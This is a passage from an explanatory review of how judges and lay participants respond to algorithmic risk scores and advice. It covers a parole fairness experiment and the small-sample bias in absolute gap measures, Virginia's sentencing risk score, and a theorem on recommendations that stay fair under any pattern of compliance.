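The two would be equivalent if people accepted a fixed share of the advice they saw, whatever the case. If they accepted 68% of it, showing the score in 25% of cases would give the model's answer in about 17% of all cases. But the acceptance rate depends on how often advice appears. Participants who always saw the score adopted it exactly in only 31% of the cases where it differed from their first answer. Even within the random condition, people who happened to get less advice followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Cutting the amount of advice by three quarters may therefore reduce its influence by much less.

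Advice also changes people's own judgement. Participants who always saw the score almost stopped giving 0% as a first answer, probably because the model never predicted 0%. People without advice gave that answer 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were better than their usual ones. With the learned rule, the share stayed at 11%. The "expert alone" baseline is therefore not fixed once people have worked with a model for a while, although the formula for random acceptance treats it as fixed.

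Comparing the learned rule with random timing does not isolate the value of good timing, because participants also saw different messages. In the learned condition, they read that their current prediction was "likely to have high error". In the random condition, they saw only the model's estimate and knew that the timing was random. Some of the learned rule's advantage could come from the warning, although acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

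*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on personal finance. It compared an adviser that always gave advice with one that withheld it in randomly chosen cases. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when some was withheld, while the others tended to accept less. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion, which selective advice reduces for confident people. If judges see themselves as experts, they might respond more like the first group, but the experiment did not involve decisions about defendants.

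Good timing matters only if people act on the advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested another learned policy, which chooses what information to show a decision-maker, and reports that the policy helped more when participants followed the advice.

### What lay participants can show about judges

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately chose laypeople because judges differ in their experience, in whether they already use a risk score and in the attitudes of their local courts. The effects of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of the advice. With laypeople, researchers can give identical cases to comparable groups and attribute any difference to the advice. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can respond to the same score differently by race and that the order of presentation matters, but much weaker evidence of how large these effects are in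 court.

Participants in the pretrial experiments differed from judges mainly in the information they had. They saw the facts that the model had used, plus race and gender, so they had little chance of correcting it with knowledge of their own. A judge may know about a new job or a threat to a witness. But judges also see much that is irrelevant, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a short profile containing only relevant facts makes unaided prediction easier than it is in a courtroom. Real judges could therefore gain or lose more by overriding a model than these participants did.

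Participants also never assessed the people whom judges had considered too dangerous to let out.

Participants in the pretrial experiments estimated risk but did not decide whether to release anyone, and the researchers chose the cut-off for calling a risk high. Unaided participants had a false-positive rate of 17.7% in the 2019 experiment, which used a cut-off of 50%, and 52.6% in the later experiment, which used 30%. Much of that difference probably comes from the cut-off. Judges choose their own cut-offs and may also weigh punishment or deterrence. A judge who detained Black defendants at an estimated risk of 30% and white defendants at 50% would create a large gap between the groups even if every estimate were unbiased, and an experiment that records only estimates could not detect it.

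## A parole experiment and the problem of few decisions per person

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked people to grant or deny parole, whereas participants in the pretrial experiments estimated risk. The researchers tested whether people decide more fairly when a chart warns them that the model advising them may be biased, and concluded that they do. With the chart, the accuracy gaps between groups were less than half as large as when participants decided alone. However, participants also made four times as many decisions with the chart, and a gap calculated from more decisions tends to be smaller even if nobody behaves differently.

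### The three conditions

The 48 participants lived in the United States and signed up through Prolific, a website for paid research. They included 12 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They saw each parole candidate's name, photograph, age, sex, race, current charge and criminal record. A decision counted as correct if it denied parole to someone who had reoffended, according to the records, or granted it to someone who had not.

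The cases came from the COMPAS data, in which base rates differ by race and sex. To remove those differences, Daish and colleagues used each sampled criminal history and its outcome in four profiles, one each for a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They drew the names and ages at random from other people of the same race and sex. Every group then had the same base rate, so perfect decisions would have closed the selection-rate gap and both error-rate gaps at once.

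Each participant worked in all three conditions, in an order that varied from person to person:

- **Alone:** 8 decisions, one for each combination of sex, race and outcome.
- **With recommendations:** 16 decisions. Each combination appeared twice, once with advice to grant parole and once with advice to deny it.
- **With recommendations and a chart:** 32 decisions. Each of the 16 cases above appeared once with a chart showing low bias and once with a chart showing high bias.

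The researchers did not use a model to produce the recommendations but balanced them against the true outcomes, so the recommendations contained no information about who would reoffend. Anyone who accepted them all would have been right exactly 50% of the time in every group, and selection rates and error rates would also have been equal across groups.

The charts were equally uninformative, because their figures came from a random-number generator. They supposedly showed how much the model's precision differed between Black and white candidates, and which facts contributed to the difference. Precision is the share of positive predictions that come true, here the share of denials that went to people who reoffended.

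| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with recommendations | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Precision | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |

The gaps are averages of absolute differences. For sex, the researchers took the difference between each participant's accuracy on male and female candidates, ignored its sign, and averaged the results over all 48 participants. They chose this measure after pilot studies because a participant who favoured men would otherwise cancel out one who favoured women. The declines in the gaps by sex and by race were both statistically significant.

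The recommendations can't account for such large declines. Someone who ignored them would agree with half of them, so 58.9% agreement implies that participants accepted only about 18% of the recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, compared with about 13% when they also saw the chart. If participants accepted advice equally often for both sexes, the mixing formula predicts that a true gap of 24.5 points would fall to about 20 points with recommendations alone and 21 with the chart.

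Daish and colleagues say it remains unclear why people behaved more fairly, although they also attribute the change to a deliberate effort to moderate the AI's bias. Participants partly understood the charts, identifying the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. But the charts were only about race, and the gap by sex fell almost as much, so a deliberate correction would have had to extend to a bias that nobody had mentioned.

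### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a participant judges men and women equally well, with a 60% chance of being right about anyone. If this person judges one man and one woman, the absolute gap in accuracy is 100 percentage points when exactly one of the two decisions is right and zero otherwise. The chance of getting exactly one right is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, so the average absolute gap is 48 points even though the participant is unbiased. Ignoring the sign makes every chance difference positive, so the differences can't cancel out.

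More decisions reduce the problem without removing it. If a person makes n decisions about each group and has a probability p of being right each time, then

expected absolute gap = (1/n) × Σ |j − k| × P(j) × P(k),

where the sum covers every combination of j correct decisions about men and k about women, and P is the binomial probability of that number. An approximation makes the pattern easier to see. Measured accuracy in one group has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the difference between two groups has twice that variance. In a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the average distance from zero is about 0.8 standard deviations, so

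expected absolute gap ≈ 0.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

Quadrupling the number of decisions therefore halves the expected gap.

Participants judged 4 people of each sex when deciding alone, 8 with recommendations and 16 with the chart, and the same numbers of each race. For an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, the exact formula gives expected gaps of 26.7, 19.2 and 13.7 points. The reported gaps were 24.5, 17.2 and 11.0 by sex, and 26.6, 16.7 and 11.1 by race. Sampling noise alone would produce a decline of about the size the study found.

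Most of the reported gaps are a little below the prediction, probably because the binomial formula slightly overstates the noise in this design. Each group contained equal numbers of reoffenders and non-reoffenders, so a participant who granted parole to everyone would have been right about exactly half of each group and had no gap. Someone who is right about 80% of non-reoffenders and 40% of reoffenders has an expected gap of about 12.5 points from 16 decisions per group, compared with 13.7 under the binomial formula.

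Gaps in error rates are calculated from even fewer decisions. When participants decided alone, each group's false-positive rate came from two non-reoffenders, so one extra mistake changed it by 50 percentage points. For an unbiased person with a false-positive rate of 30%, the expected gap between groups is 33 points with two non-reoffenders per group, 25 with four and 18 with eight. The reported gaps were 29, 23 and 13 points by sex, and 40, 20 and 17 by race. All the fairness measures come from the same decisions and become less noisy together, so improvement in all of them is not independent confirmation of an effect.

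Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of group disparities are too high on average when groups are small, even if a model performs equally well for every group. They trained a classifier on the Adult data and compared its true-positive rates across racial groups and across age groups. Ordinary 95% intervals indicated clear differences between groups, but intervals corrected for sampling noise included zero.

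A similar problem once affected estimates of the national trend in income segregation. US censuses up to 2000 collected income data from about one household in six, but the survey that replaced them collected it from only about one in twelve. In *Has Income Segregation Really Increased?*, Reardon, Bischoff and colleagues (2018) found that the smaller samples had inflated the apparent rise in segregation. After correction, segregation among families had still risen since 2000, but by half as much as earlier work had reported.

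### The researchers' reply and a better test

Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues considered the unequal numbers of questions. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly generates random artificial data, and found that the extra variability was "non-significant". They do not report which quantity they simulated or its average in each condition. If it was accuracy, the simulation would not have revealed the problem, because the number of questions doesn't change a person's expected accuracy.

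A simulation of absolute gaps should have revealed the problem. For 48 unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, the average gap would be 13 points smaller with 32 decisions than with 8, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a simple comparison of those two conditions would find a significant difference more than 90% of the time. Varying the order of the conditions doesn't solve the problem either, because participants answered 32 questions with the chart whether it came first or last.

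A researcher could test this by using equal numbers of decisions. For each participant and condition, they could randomly pick one decision for each combination of sex, race and outcome, calculate the gap from those eight decisions, and average the result over many random picks. Unbiased people would then have nearly the same expected gap in all three conditions. If the gap still fell, that would be evidence that the recommendations or the chart had made decisions fairer.

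This method discards some information at each pick. An alternative keeps all the decisions and subtracts the noise. If each decision is an independent trial, then on average

squared measured gap = squared true gap + 2p(1 − p)/n.

Lum and colleagues' correction also subtracts sampling variance. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) apply such methods to experiments in which researchers sent fictitious job applications to many employers, typically four to each, with names that suggested the applicant's race. No single employer made enough decisions to give a reliable estimate of its racial gap, but the data from all employers together showed how much the true gaps varied. This requires at least two applications per group to each employer, and each parole participant made at least four decisions per group.

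The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough version of this test, because an average squared gap equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. For decisions made alone, the racial gap had a mean of 26.6 points and a standard deviation of 22.1, so the average squared gap was just under 1,200 squared percentage points. Sampling noise alone would produce an average of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.12, or 1,200 in the same units. The average squared gap is also below the level expected from noise for sex in this condition, and for both race and sex in the other two conditions. Subtracting the noise therefore leaves no sign of bias in any condition, and so no sign of a reduction in bias.

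The participants may still have been biased. If each had a true gap of 15 points, some favouring men and others women, these gaps would add only 225 to the expected 1,200 for decisions made alone. In a sample of 48 people, chance would typically move the average by about that much. The binomial formula also overstates the noise, so the subtraction may hide some real bias.

### An average precision of 45%

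Precision rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart helped participants deny parole to the right people. The starting figure is odd, however, because half of the candidates were reoffenders. Anyone who is right about more than half of such cases must have denied parole to more reoffenders than non-reoffenders, if they denied it to anyone. If d is the share of candidates denied parole, then

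precision = 0.5 + (accuracy − 0.5) / 2d.

Someone with 60% accuracy who denies parole to 40% of candidates has a precision of 62.5%, close to the figure with the chart. Average precision across participants can be lower than 50% if some deny parole to very few people and are usually wrong about them, but 45% is still surprising when average accuracy is 60%.

How Daish and colleagues scored participants who denied nobody might explain it. Precision is undefined for these participants because there are no denials to divide by. A common software function, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_score*, returns zero by default in this case, with a warning. Daish and colleagues do not give their scoring rule. If 36 participants had an average precision of 60% and the other 12 denied nobody and scored zero, the overall average would be 45%. If only 5 scored zero and the other 43 averaged 60%,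 it would be about 54%, close to the reported figure with recommendations alone.

Zeros would also become rarer with more questions. Someone who denies parole to one candidate in ten, on average, has a 43% chance of denying nobody in 8 cases, 19% in 16 and 3% in 32. The average could therefore rise even if participants' judgement did not improve. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, warn that mishandling undefined results can make evaluations misleading. The scoring rule and the number of participants in each condition who denied nobody would show whether this happened here.

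### How to check a measured gap

A measured gap is easier to interpret when compared with the gap expected from an unbiased person with the same accuracy and number of decisions. Suppose a loan officer has decided 20 applications from men and 20 from women, with 80% accuracy overall and a 10-point gap between the sexes. The approximation gives an expected gap of 0.8 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 20), which is also about 10 points, so the officer's record is no evidence of bias. An unbiased person with 60% accuracy would need about 120 decisions per group to bring the expected gap down to 5 points.

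Economists have long used the same comparison for segregation. Carrington and Troske (1997, *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units*) point out that small units look segregated even when people are assigned to them at random, and they measure departures from random assignment instead of from perfect evenness. An R function, documented in *Calculates expected values when true segregation is zero*, simulates this benchmark for a user's own data.

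A fixed limit on gaps between groups does not account for the number of cases. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) applied a 10-point limit on selection-rate gaps to small subgroups in COMPAS. For one subgroup, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half of the random splits of the data. A test that adjusted for group size gave the same result in every split. In a large subgroup, the same test detected a gap that was within the limit.

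The benchmark should also come from the population under review. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated audits of decisions about people in different cities. Thresholds borrowed from another city wrongly flagged up to 21% of fair systems, compared with 3% to 6% for thresholds calculated for the city itself. However, the share of unfair systems detected also fell, from 27% with borrowed thresholds to 22% with local ones.

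Another option is to keep the sign of each person's gap and average over many people, so that chance differences cancel. With 48 participants, the average signed gap has a standard error of about 5 points if each participant judges four people per group, and about 2.5 points if each judges 16 per group. An average near zero means that the groups fared about equally well overall, but individuals' opposite biases can also cancel, which is why Daish and colleagues ignored the sign.

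Kline and Walters' approach can detect such individual differences without treating every chance gap as bias. If two white and two Black applicants are equally qualified, an employer that ignores race and calls back two of them will choose both white applicants one time in six, so that result alone is weak evidence of discrimination. But after analysing all the employers in one experiment together, Kline and Walters estimated that at least 85% of the jobs with this result involved discrimination.

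## Virginia judges and a sentencing risk score

Chance differences between groups matter less when researchers can study tens of thousands of decisions. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2002 and has kept records of all its felony sentences since 1995. Researchers have used these records to study how judges responded to the score, and to design recommendations that would not widen the gap between groups no matter how judges responded.

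### A score for keeping low-risk offenders out of prison

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it also aimed to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (VCSC) developed a risk score to help choose whom to divert, tried an early version in six judicial circuits and launched a revised version statewide on 1 July 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) evaluated the effects.

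A probation officer or prosecutor calculates the score for people convicted of a drug offence, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. The score is meant to predict whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. It assigns points for age, sex, employment, marital status, the current offence and criminal history, but not race. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier stays in jail or prison add 9.

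The commission chose a cut-off to identify the lowest-risk quarter of offenders. When someone scores below it, the judge's cover sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". For a person facing jail, this means probation or another penalty without custody. For a person facing prison, it can also mean a shorter stay in jail. Judges can ignore the recommendation. Prosecutors also influence sentences, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and the two sides often agree on a sentence for the judge to approve.

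### How often judges followed it

Judges diverted 44% of the offenders whose sheets recommended diversion and 16% of the others. The 44% overstates the effect of the recommendation, because judges would have diverted some of these people anyway. To isolate the effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups were alike in age, race, criminal history and recommended sentence, but only those below the cut-off were recommended for diversion. Those above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

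Judges followed the recommendation less often over time, for 45% to 50% of low-risk offenders in the early years but only 35% to 40% by the 2010s. In a survey of Virginia judges, about half said that they always or almost always considered the score, while one who did not compared using it to going to psychics.

The judge had reason to say that prediction is difficult. In the *Online Appendix* to the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) tested how well the score ranks offenders. When they compared one person who reoffended with one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A more complex model with additional information about each case reached only 59%.

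### Race and age at the same score

The score itself favoured white and older offenders. Among people with the same guideline sentence, white offenders were 11 percentage points more likely than Black offenders to score below the cut-off, and people aged 23 or over were 15 points more likely than younger ones. The racial difference came mainly from earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status.

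Judges' decisions added further differences by race and age. Among offenders above the cut-off, judges diverted Black offenders about 3 percentage points less often than white offenders with the same score and guideline sentence. Below the cut-off, the racial difference was not statistically significant. On both sides of the cut-off, judges diverted people under 23 more often, by 6 to 7 percentage points.

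The same pattern is clearer in sentence lengths. The appendix compares people with the same score and guideline sentence who came before the same judge, adjusting for sex, employment and marital status. Black offenders received sentences about 12% longer than others, and people under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac then adjusted for a second prediction of reoffending, which did use race, and both differences hardly changed. Differences in risk therefore don't explain the longer sentences for Black offenders, at least as far as court records can predict risk.

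Leniency towards the young was probably deliberate. Courts have long given young people milder sentences because they are less mature and seem less to blame, although they are more likely to reoffend. A judge may therefore intend to override the score even when doing so makes the judge's decisions less accurate as predictions of reoffending.

A later study by Yi-Jen Ho covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to Tulane University's January 2024 press release, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges were less willing to follow a recommendation of alternative punishment when the offender was Black. Black offenders missed out on probation 6% more often than otherwise similar offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. Ho found that judges followed recommendations selectively for low-risk offenders, whereas Stevenson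 and Doleac's 2019 comparison had found no clear racial difference in diversion.

### Incarceration, reoffending and racial gaps

Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's overall effect by comparing the change in sentences for eligible offenders after July 2002 with the change for offenders the score did not cover. This comparison removes any trend that affected both groups equally. The score had no detectable effect on the overall incarceration rate or on average sentence length, even though the state had introduced it to reduce both.

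The score did change who went to prison. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges had apparently treated the absence of a tick as a warning, although the commission meant the score only as a reason for leniency. This also explains why Ho found that the recommendations reduced incarceration among low-risk offenders, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, even though overall incarceration did not fall.

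Reoffending did not fall, even though locking up riskier people should have reduced it. In the 2019 version of the study, the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude only that public safety did not detectably improve. Reoffending did not fall partly because judges continued to treat young offenders, who had the highest risk, leniently.

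Ho reached a more favourable conclusion. Reoffending was about 14% among people whom judges diverted on the tool's advice, and about 26% among people whom judges incarcerated against it. But judges chose whom to incarcerate, and may have correctly seen a danger that the score missed. The comparison at the cut-off is less open to this objection, and it favours incarceration. People just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, probably because more of them were locked up for part of that time.

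Racial gaps did not change detectably across the state, although the data could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black offenders' sentences relative to white offenders'. This is compatible with selective compliance because the change is measured against judges' decisions before 2002. Judges already sentenced Black offenders more harshly then, so they could continue to do so at every score without widening the gap.

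In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac also report a more worrying result for the half of judges whom the cut-off affected most. In their courts, the incarceration rate of Black offenders rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white offenders, and relative sentence length rose by about 17%. Ge and colleagues cite this finding to motivate their own work. It is weaker evidence than the statewide result, because the cut-off estimates for individual judges are noisy and these judges may differ from others in more than their use of the score. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention the finding, and the appendix has no results for these courts.

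Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. In the 2019 version, the incarceration rate for people under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders. The actual increase was 4 points, so judges prevented nearly three quarters of it by overriding the score. The effect on racial disparity depends on what full acceptance means. If every low-risk offender had avoided custody, incarceration of Black offenders would have risen by about 3 points in relative terms, according to the appendix. If low-risk offenders facing prison had instead received 12 months in jail, there would have been no relative increase.

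Full acceptance would also have come closer to the reform's original goal, reducing incarceration of eligible offenders by about 19 points under the first assumption and 7 points under the second. Virginia could not now automate the decision to get this result, because Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires a human decision-maker in every sentencing decision. According to VCSC's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*, the state still uses a risk assessment for drug and property offenders, so the assessment's effects still depend on how judges respond.

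### Recommendations that are safe under any response

An institution can't know how people will respond to a model before it introduces one. Ge and colleagues therefore looked for recommendations that would never make decisions less fair than they were before, whatever the response. Besides the compliance function c(x, a), which is 1 where the judge adopts the model's decision and 0 elsewhere, their model has two parts:

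- The expert policy, π_H(x, a), is the probability that a judge who has no recommendation makes the favourable decision for someone with record x in group a.
- The recommendation policy, π_A(x, a), is the same probability for the model.

The final policy is then

π_C(x, a) = c(x, a) × π_A(x, a) + (1 − c(x, a)) × π_H(x, a).

Ge and colleagues mainly use equal opportunity as their standard of fairness. In sentencing, the people who deserve leniency are those who would not reoffend, so a group's rate under a policy π is the average of π(x, a) over its members who would not reoffend. The gap, α(π), is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates. Group 1 is the one the judge treats better when deciding alone.

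Their theorem says that no compliance function can make the final gap larger than the judge's own if and only if

π_A(x, 0) ≥ π_H(x, 0) for every x,

π_A(x, 1) ≤ π_H(x, 1) for every x,

α(π_A) ≤ α(π_H).

Compared with the judge, the recommendations must be at least as favourable to the worse-treated group, no more favourable to the better-treated group, and no less fair overall. Ge and colleagues call such recommendations compliance-robustly fair.

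Suppose everyone has the same record, and a judge deciding alone gives a reduced sentence to 40% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The table shows the gap that four sets of recommendations would produce. A negative gap favours group 0.

| Recommended for group 0 and group 1 | Accept none | Accept all | Accept for group 1 only | Accept for group 0 only | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | +10 | 0 | +20 | −10 | No |
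| 45% and 45% | +10 | 0 | +5 | +5 | Yes |
| 60% and 45% | +10 | −15 | +5 | −10 | No |
| 42% and 48% | +10 | +6 | +8 | +8 | Yes |

The first row is the earlier example of selective compliance. It breaks the second condition because 60% is more than the judge would give group 1. Recommending 45% for both groups meets all three conditions. If the judge accepts a random share q₀ of recommendations for group 0 and q₁ for group 1, the gap is 10 − 5q₀ − 5q₁, which never exceeds 10. The recommendations of 60% and 45% move both groups in the right direction but go too far, so full acceptance would create a larger gap in favour of group 0.

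The proof follows the same reasoning. Under the first two conditions, compliance can only raise group 0's rate and lower group 1's, so the original gap can't grow. The gap could still reverse, but by no more than under full acceptance, which the third condition limits. To prove that each condition is necessary, Ge and colleagues describe a judge who could widen the gap if that condition failed. For example, if the model is harsher than the judge towards group 0 for even one kind of record, the judge could widen the gap by following the model only for those people.

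So it isn't enough for the conditions to hold on average. Suppose group 0 has two equally common kinds of record, and the judge is lenient towards 30% of people with the first and 50% of people with the second. The model recommends leniency for 50% and 40%, so its average of 45% is closer to group 1's 50% than the judge's average of 40%. If the judge follows the model only for the second kind, the rates become 30% and 40%, or 35% on average. If group 1 stays at 50%, the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 15.

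If a judge is already perfectly fair, the only robust recommendations are the decisions the judge would have made anyway. Any other recommendation could open a gap between the groups if the judge followed it for only one of them.

### The simulation with Virginia's judges

Ge and colleagues tested these ideas on 22,433 Virginia sentencing events from 2000 to 2004. They used 15,106 events from before the score's launch to estimate each judge's own policy, based on when judges sentenced below the guidelines. They used the other 7,327 events, from 2003 and 2004, as test cases and to determine when judges had complied with the tool. The two groups were Black and white defendants, and the outcome was reoffending within three years of release.

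They then simulated how 170 judges would have decided with recommendations from three alternative models: the most accurate model overall, the most accurate model that satisfied equal opportunity on its own, and the most accurate robust model. The results below are relative to the judge deciding alone.

| Model giving the recommendations | Judges whose decisions became less fair |
|---|---|
| Most accurate | 54% |
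| Fair on its own | 14% |
| Robust | 2 of 170, by a negligible amount |

The model that was fair on its own improved both accuracy and fairness on average, but it made 27% of judges less accurate. Defendants who appear before those judges can therefore be worse off even though the average improves. The robust model improved both measures for almost every judge.

The judges whose fairness worsened most were especially likely to comply with the model when it was more lenient towards white defendants than they were. The second condition guards against this behaviour, which had no significant effect under the robust model. That model never recommends more leniency for white defendants than a judge who favours them would have given.

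The robust model's good result follows partly from how it was tested. Ge and colleagues used the same estimate of each judge's policy to design the recommendations and to measure whether they improved on that policy, so the theorem nearly guarantees that fairness will not get worse. The simulation is more informative about the other two models, which had no such guarantee.

In the same simulation, Virginia's actual tool made nearly every judge less accurate and less fair. Ge and colleagues present this as consistent with Stevenson and Doleac, although that study found no detectable change in racial gaps across the state. Ge and colleagues compared estimated policies by how often people who did not reoffend received a reduced sentence, whereas Stevenson and Doleac compared actual incarceration and sentence lengths, using ineligible offenders to account for other changes in sentencing. Stevenson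 and Doleac's estimate is better evidence of how the tool affected racial gaps in punishment.

### When fairness, robustness and accuracy conflict

Ideally, an institution's recommendations would be fair on their own, robust to any response and more accurate than the judge. Ge and colleagues prove that this can be impossible. In their example, nothing is known about people except their group. In group 1, 90% of people would not reoffend, compared with 10% in group 0. The judge scores the chance of not reoffending at 0.90 for group 1 and 0.05 for group 0. The judge's loss, which is the average squared difference between score and outcome, is 0.091.

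The most accurate scores are 0.90 and 0.10, which reduce the loss to 0.090. They are also robust, because they are more favourable than the judge to group 0, no more favourable to group 1, and have a smaller gap. But they are far from fair on their own. A fair model would have to give both groups the same score, because group membership is its only input. The best single score is 0.50, with a loss of 0.25, nearly three times the judge's.

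The example is extreme because real records contain much more than group membership. It also depends on a judge whose predictions are already close to the best possible. The conflict disappears if the most accurate model is also fair, provided that the judge is unfair and has made errors that a robust model can correct. Ge and colleagues think such a model is unlikely in practice, and suggest that designers may do better to drop the requirement that recommendations be fair on their own. For example, the recommendations of 42% and 48% in the last row of the earlier table would fail an ordinary fairness audit, but they could never make this judge's decisions less fair.

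Robustness also limits which of a judge's errors a model can correct. A robust model can only recommend more leniency for group 0 and less for group 1, so it cannot, for example, correct a judge who is too harsh on some people in group 1. It can improve accuracy whenever the judge has a gap and is too harsh on some people in group 0 or too lenient on some in group 1. If the judge's only errors are being too lenient on group 0 or too harsh on group 1, no robust model can be more accurate than the judge.

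### What the guarantee depends on

Ge and colleagues estimated compliance from how judges had responded to Virginia's existing tool, and assumed that judges would respond to the new models in the same way. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, but point out that the robust model's guarantee holds under any new pattern of compliance. This is a good reply for the robust model, but the other models' figures of 54% and 14% could be higher or lower if judges changed their behaviour.

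A more serious difficulty is that the designer must know what each judge would do without advice. Ge and colleagues reply that if the estimate of the judge's policy is never wrong by more than ε, the final gap can exceed the judge's original gap by at most 4ε. With an error of 2.5 percentage points, a 10-point gap could still double. The error also has to be small for every kind of record, including rare ones for which a judge may have decided only a few cases. A judge's own policy can also change after using a model for some time, as participants' first answers did in Noti and Chen's experiment.

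Designing recommendations around each judge's policy could also mean that two defendants with identical records get different recommendations because they came before different judges.

The guarantee also assumes that compliance depends only on the record, the group and the recommendation policy. A judge who knows something that isn't in the record can comply differently from case to case. Suppose the model recommends leniency for 45 of 100 people in each group, as in the robust example. Without the model, the judge would be lenient to 50 people in group 1, including 30 of the model's 45, and to 40 people in group 0, all of whom are among the model's 45. If the judge also follows every recommendation of leniency, 65 people in group 1 and 45 in group 0 would receive it. The gap between the groups would double from 10 to 20 points, although the recommendations meet all three conditions.

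Finally, the robust model uses race as an input, so a Black and a white defendant with the same record can receive different recommendations. Virginia's score deliberately leaves race out. The theorem shows when a robust model could do so too. A recommendation that is the same for both groups must satisfy

π_H(x, 0) ≤ π_A(x) ≤ π_H(x, 1) for every x,

so it has to lie between the judge's rates for Black and white defendants with the same record. This is possible if the judge is never more lenient towards the generally worse-treated group. If the judge is more lenient towards that group for even one kind of record, no race-blind recommendation can be robust. The designer would in any case need data on race to find out what the judge's two rates are.

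### Why removing group information can widen a gap

Leaving race or sex out of a prediction removes differences in decisions about otherwise identical people when the model decides alone. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that it can increase these differences when a biased person makes the decision. In their model, the biased decision-maker mistakenly believes that two groups differ more than they do, and revises this belief only if the prediction contains information about the difference.

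Suppose a judge believes that, among people with a certain record, 40% of Black offenders and 20% of white offenders will reoffend. The true figures are 32% and 28%, and the two groups are equally large. A race-blind model predicts 30% for everyone. This matches the judge's overall average, so the judge has no reason to change either estimate, and the gap between them stays at 20 points. If the prediction had been higher or lower, the judge would have moved both estimates by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged.

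A model that uses race would predict 32% and 28%. If the judge weights the prediction at 0.75 and the earlier belief at 0.25, the estimates become 34% and 26%. As with random acceptance, the final gap is a weighted average of the two original gaps, here 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 points. The race-blind model would be fairer if it decided alone, with a gap of zero instead of 4 points, but with this judge it leaves a gap of 20 points instead of 8.

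The result depends on the judge exaggerating the difference between the groups. A judge who believed that the groups did not differ would keep a gap of zero with the race-blind model, but would move to a gap of 3 points with the model that uses race. Predictions that use race can also pass on errors in the data. If police record a larger share of one group's offences, these predictions would lead the judge to think that the group is more dangerous than it is.

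Virginia's judges received a race-blind score but could see each defendant's race, which is the situation Gillis and colleagues describe. Their model offers one possible reason why Black offenders received longer sentences than white offenders with the same score. The sentencing records can't confirm this explanation, because the same pattern would appear if judges punished Black offenders more harshly for reasons unrelated to risk.

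Gillis and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment about mathematics scores. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people, and estimated how well the person had done. Some participants saw an average that combined men and women, while others saw an average for the test-taker's own gender. Women had done better than men, but participants who saw the combined average predicted higher scores for men on average. With separate averages, the gap between predictions for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

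The preliminary analysis suggests that participants misjudged how the relationship between education, age and mathematical ability differed between men and women, which lowered their estimates for women overall. This mistake differs from the one in the judge example because participants did not rate women below men with similar profiles. Separate averages corrected much of the error, but participants still did not predict the women's actual lead.

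## Bail judges who override or follow a recommendation

Bail judges have a narrower task than sentencing judges in Virginia. Bail law generally lets them consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit an offence before trial, so a wish to punish shouldn't explain their overrides. That should make mistaken overrides easier to identify, but a court can observe whether a defendant does either only if the judge releases that person.

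### When detention hides the outcome

When a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the defendant cannot miss court or offend, so nobody learns whether the judge or the algorithm was right. Scoring the algorithm only on released defendants leaves out every case in which the judge was stricter than the algorithm.

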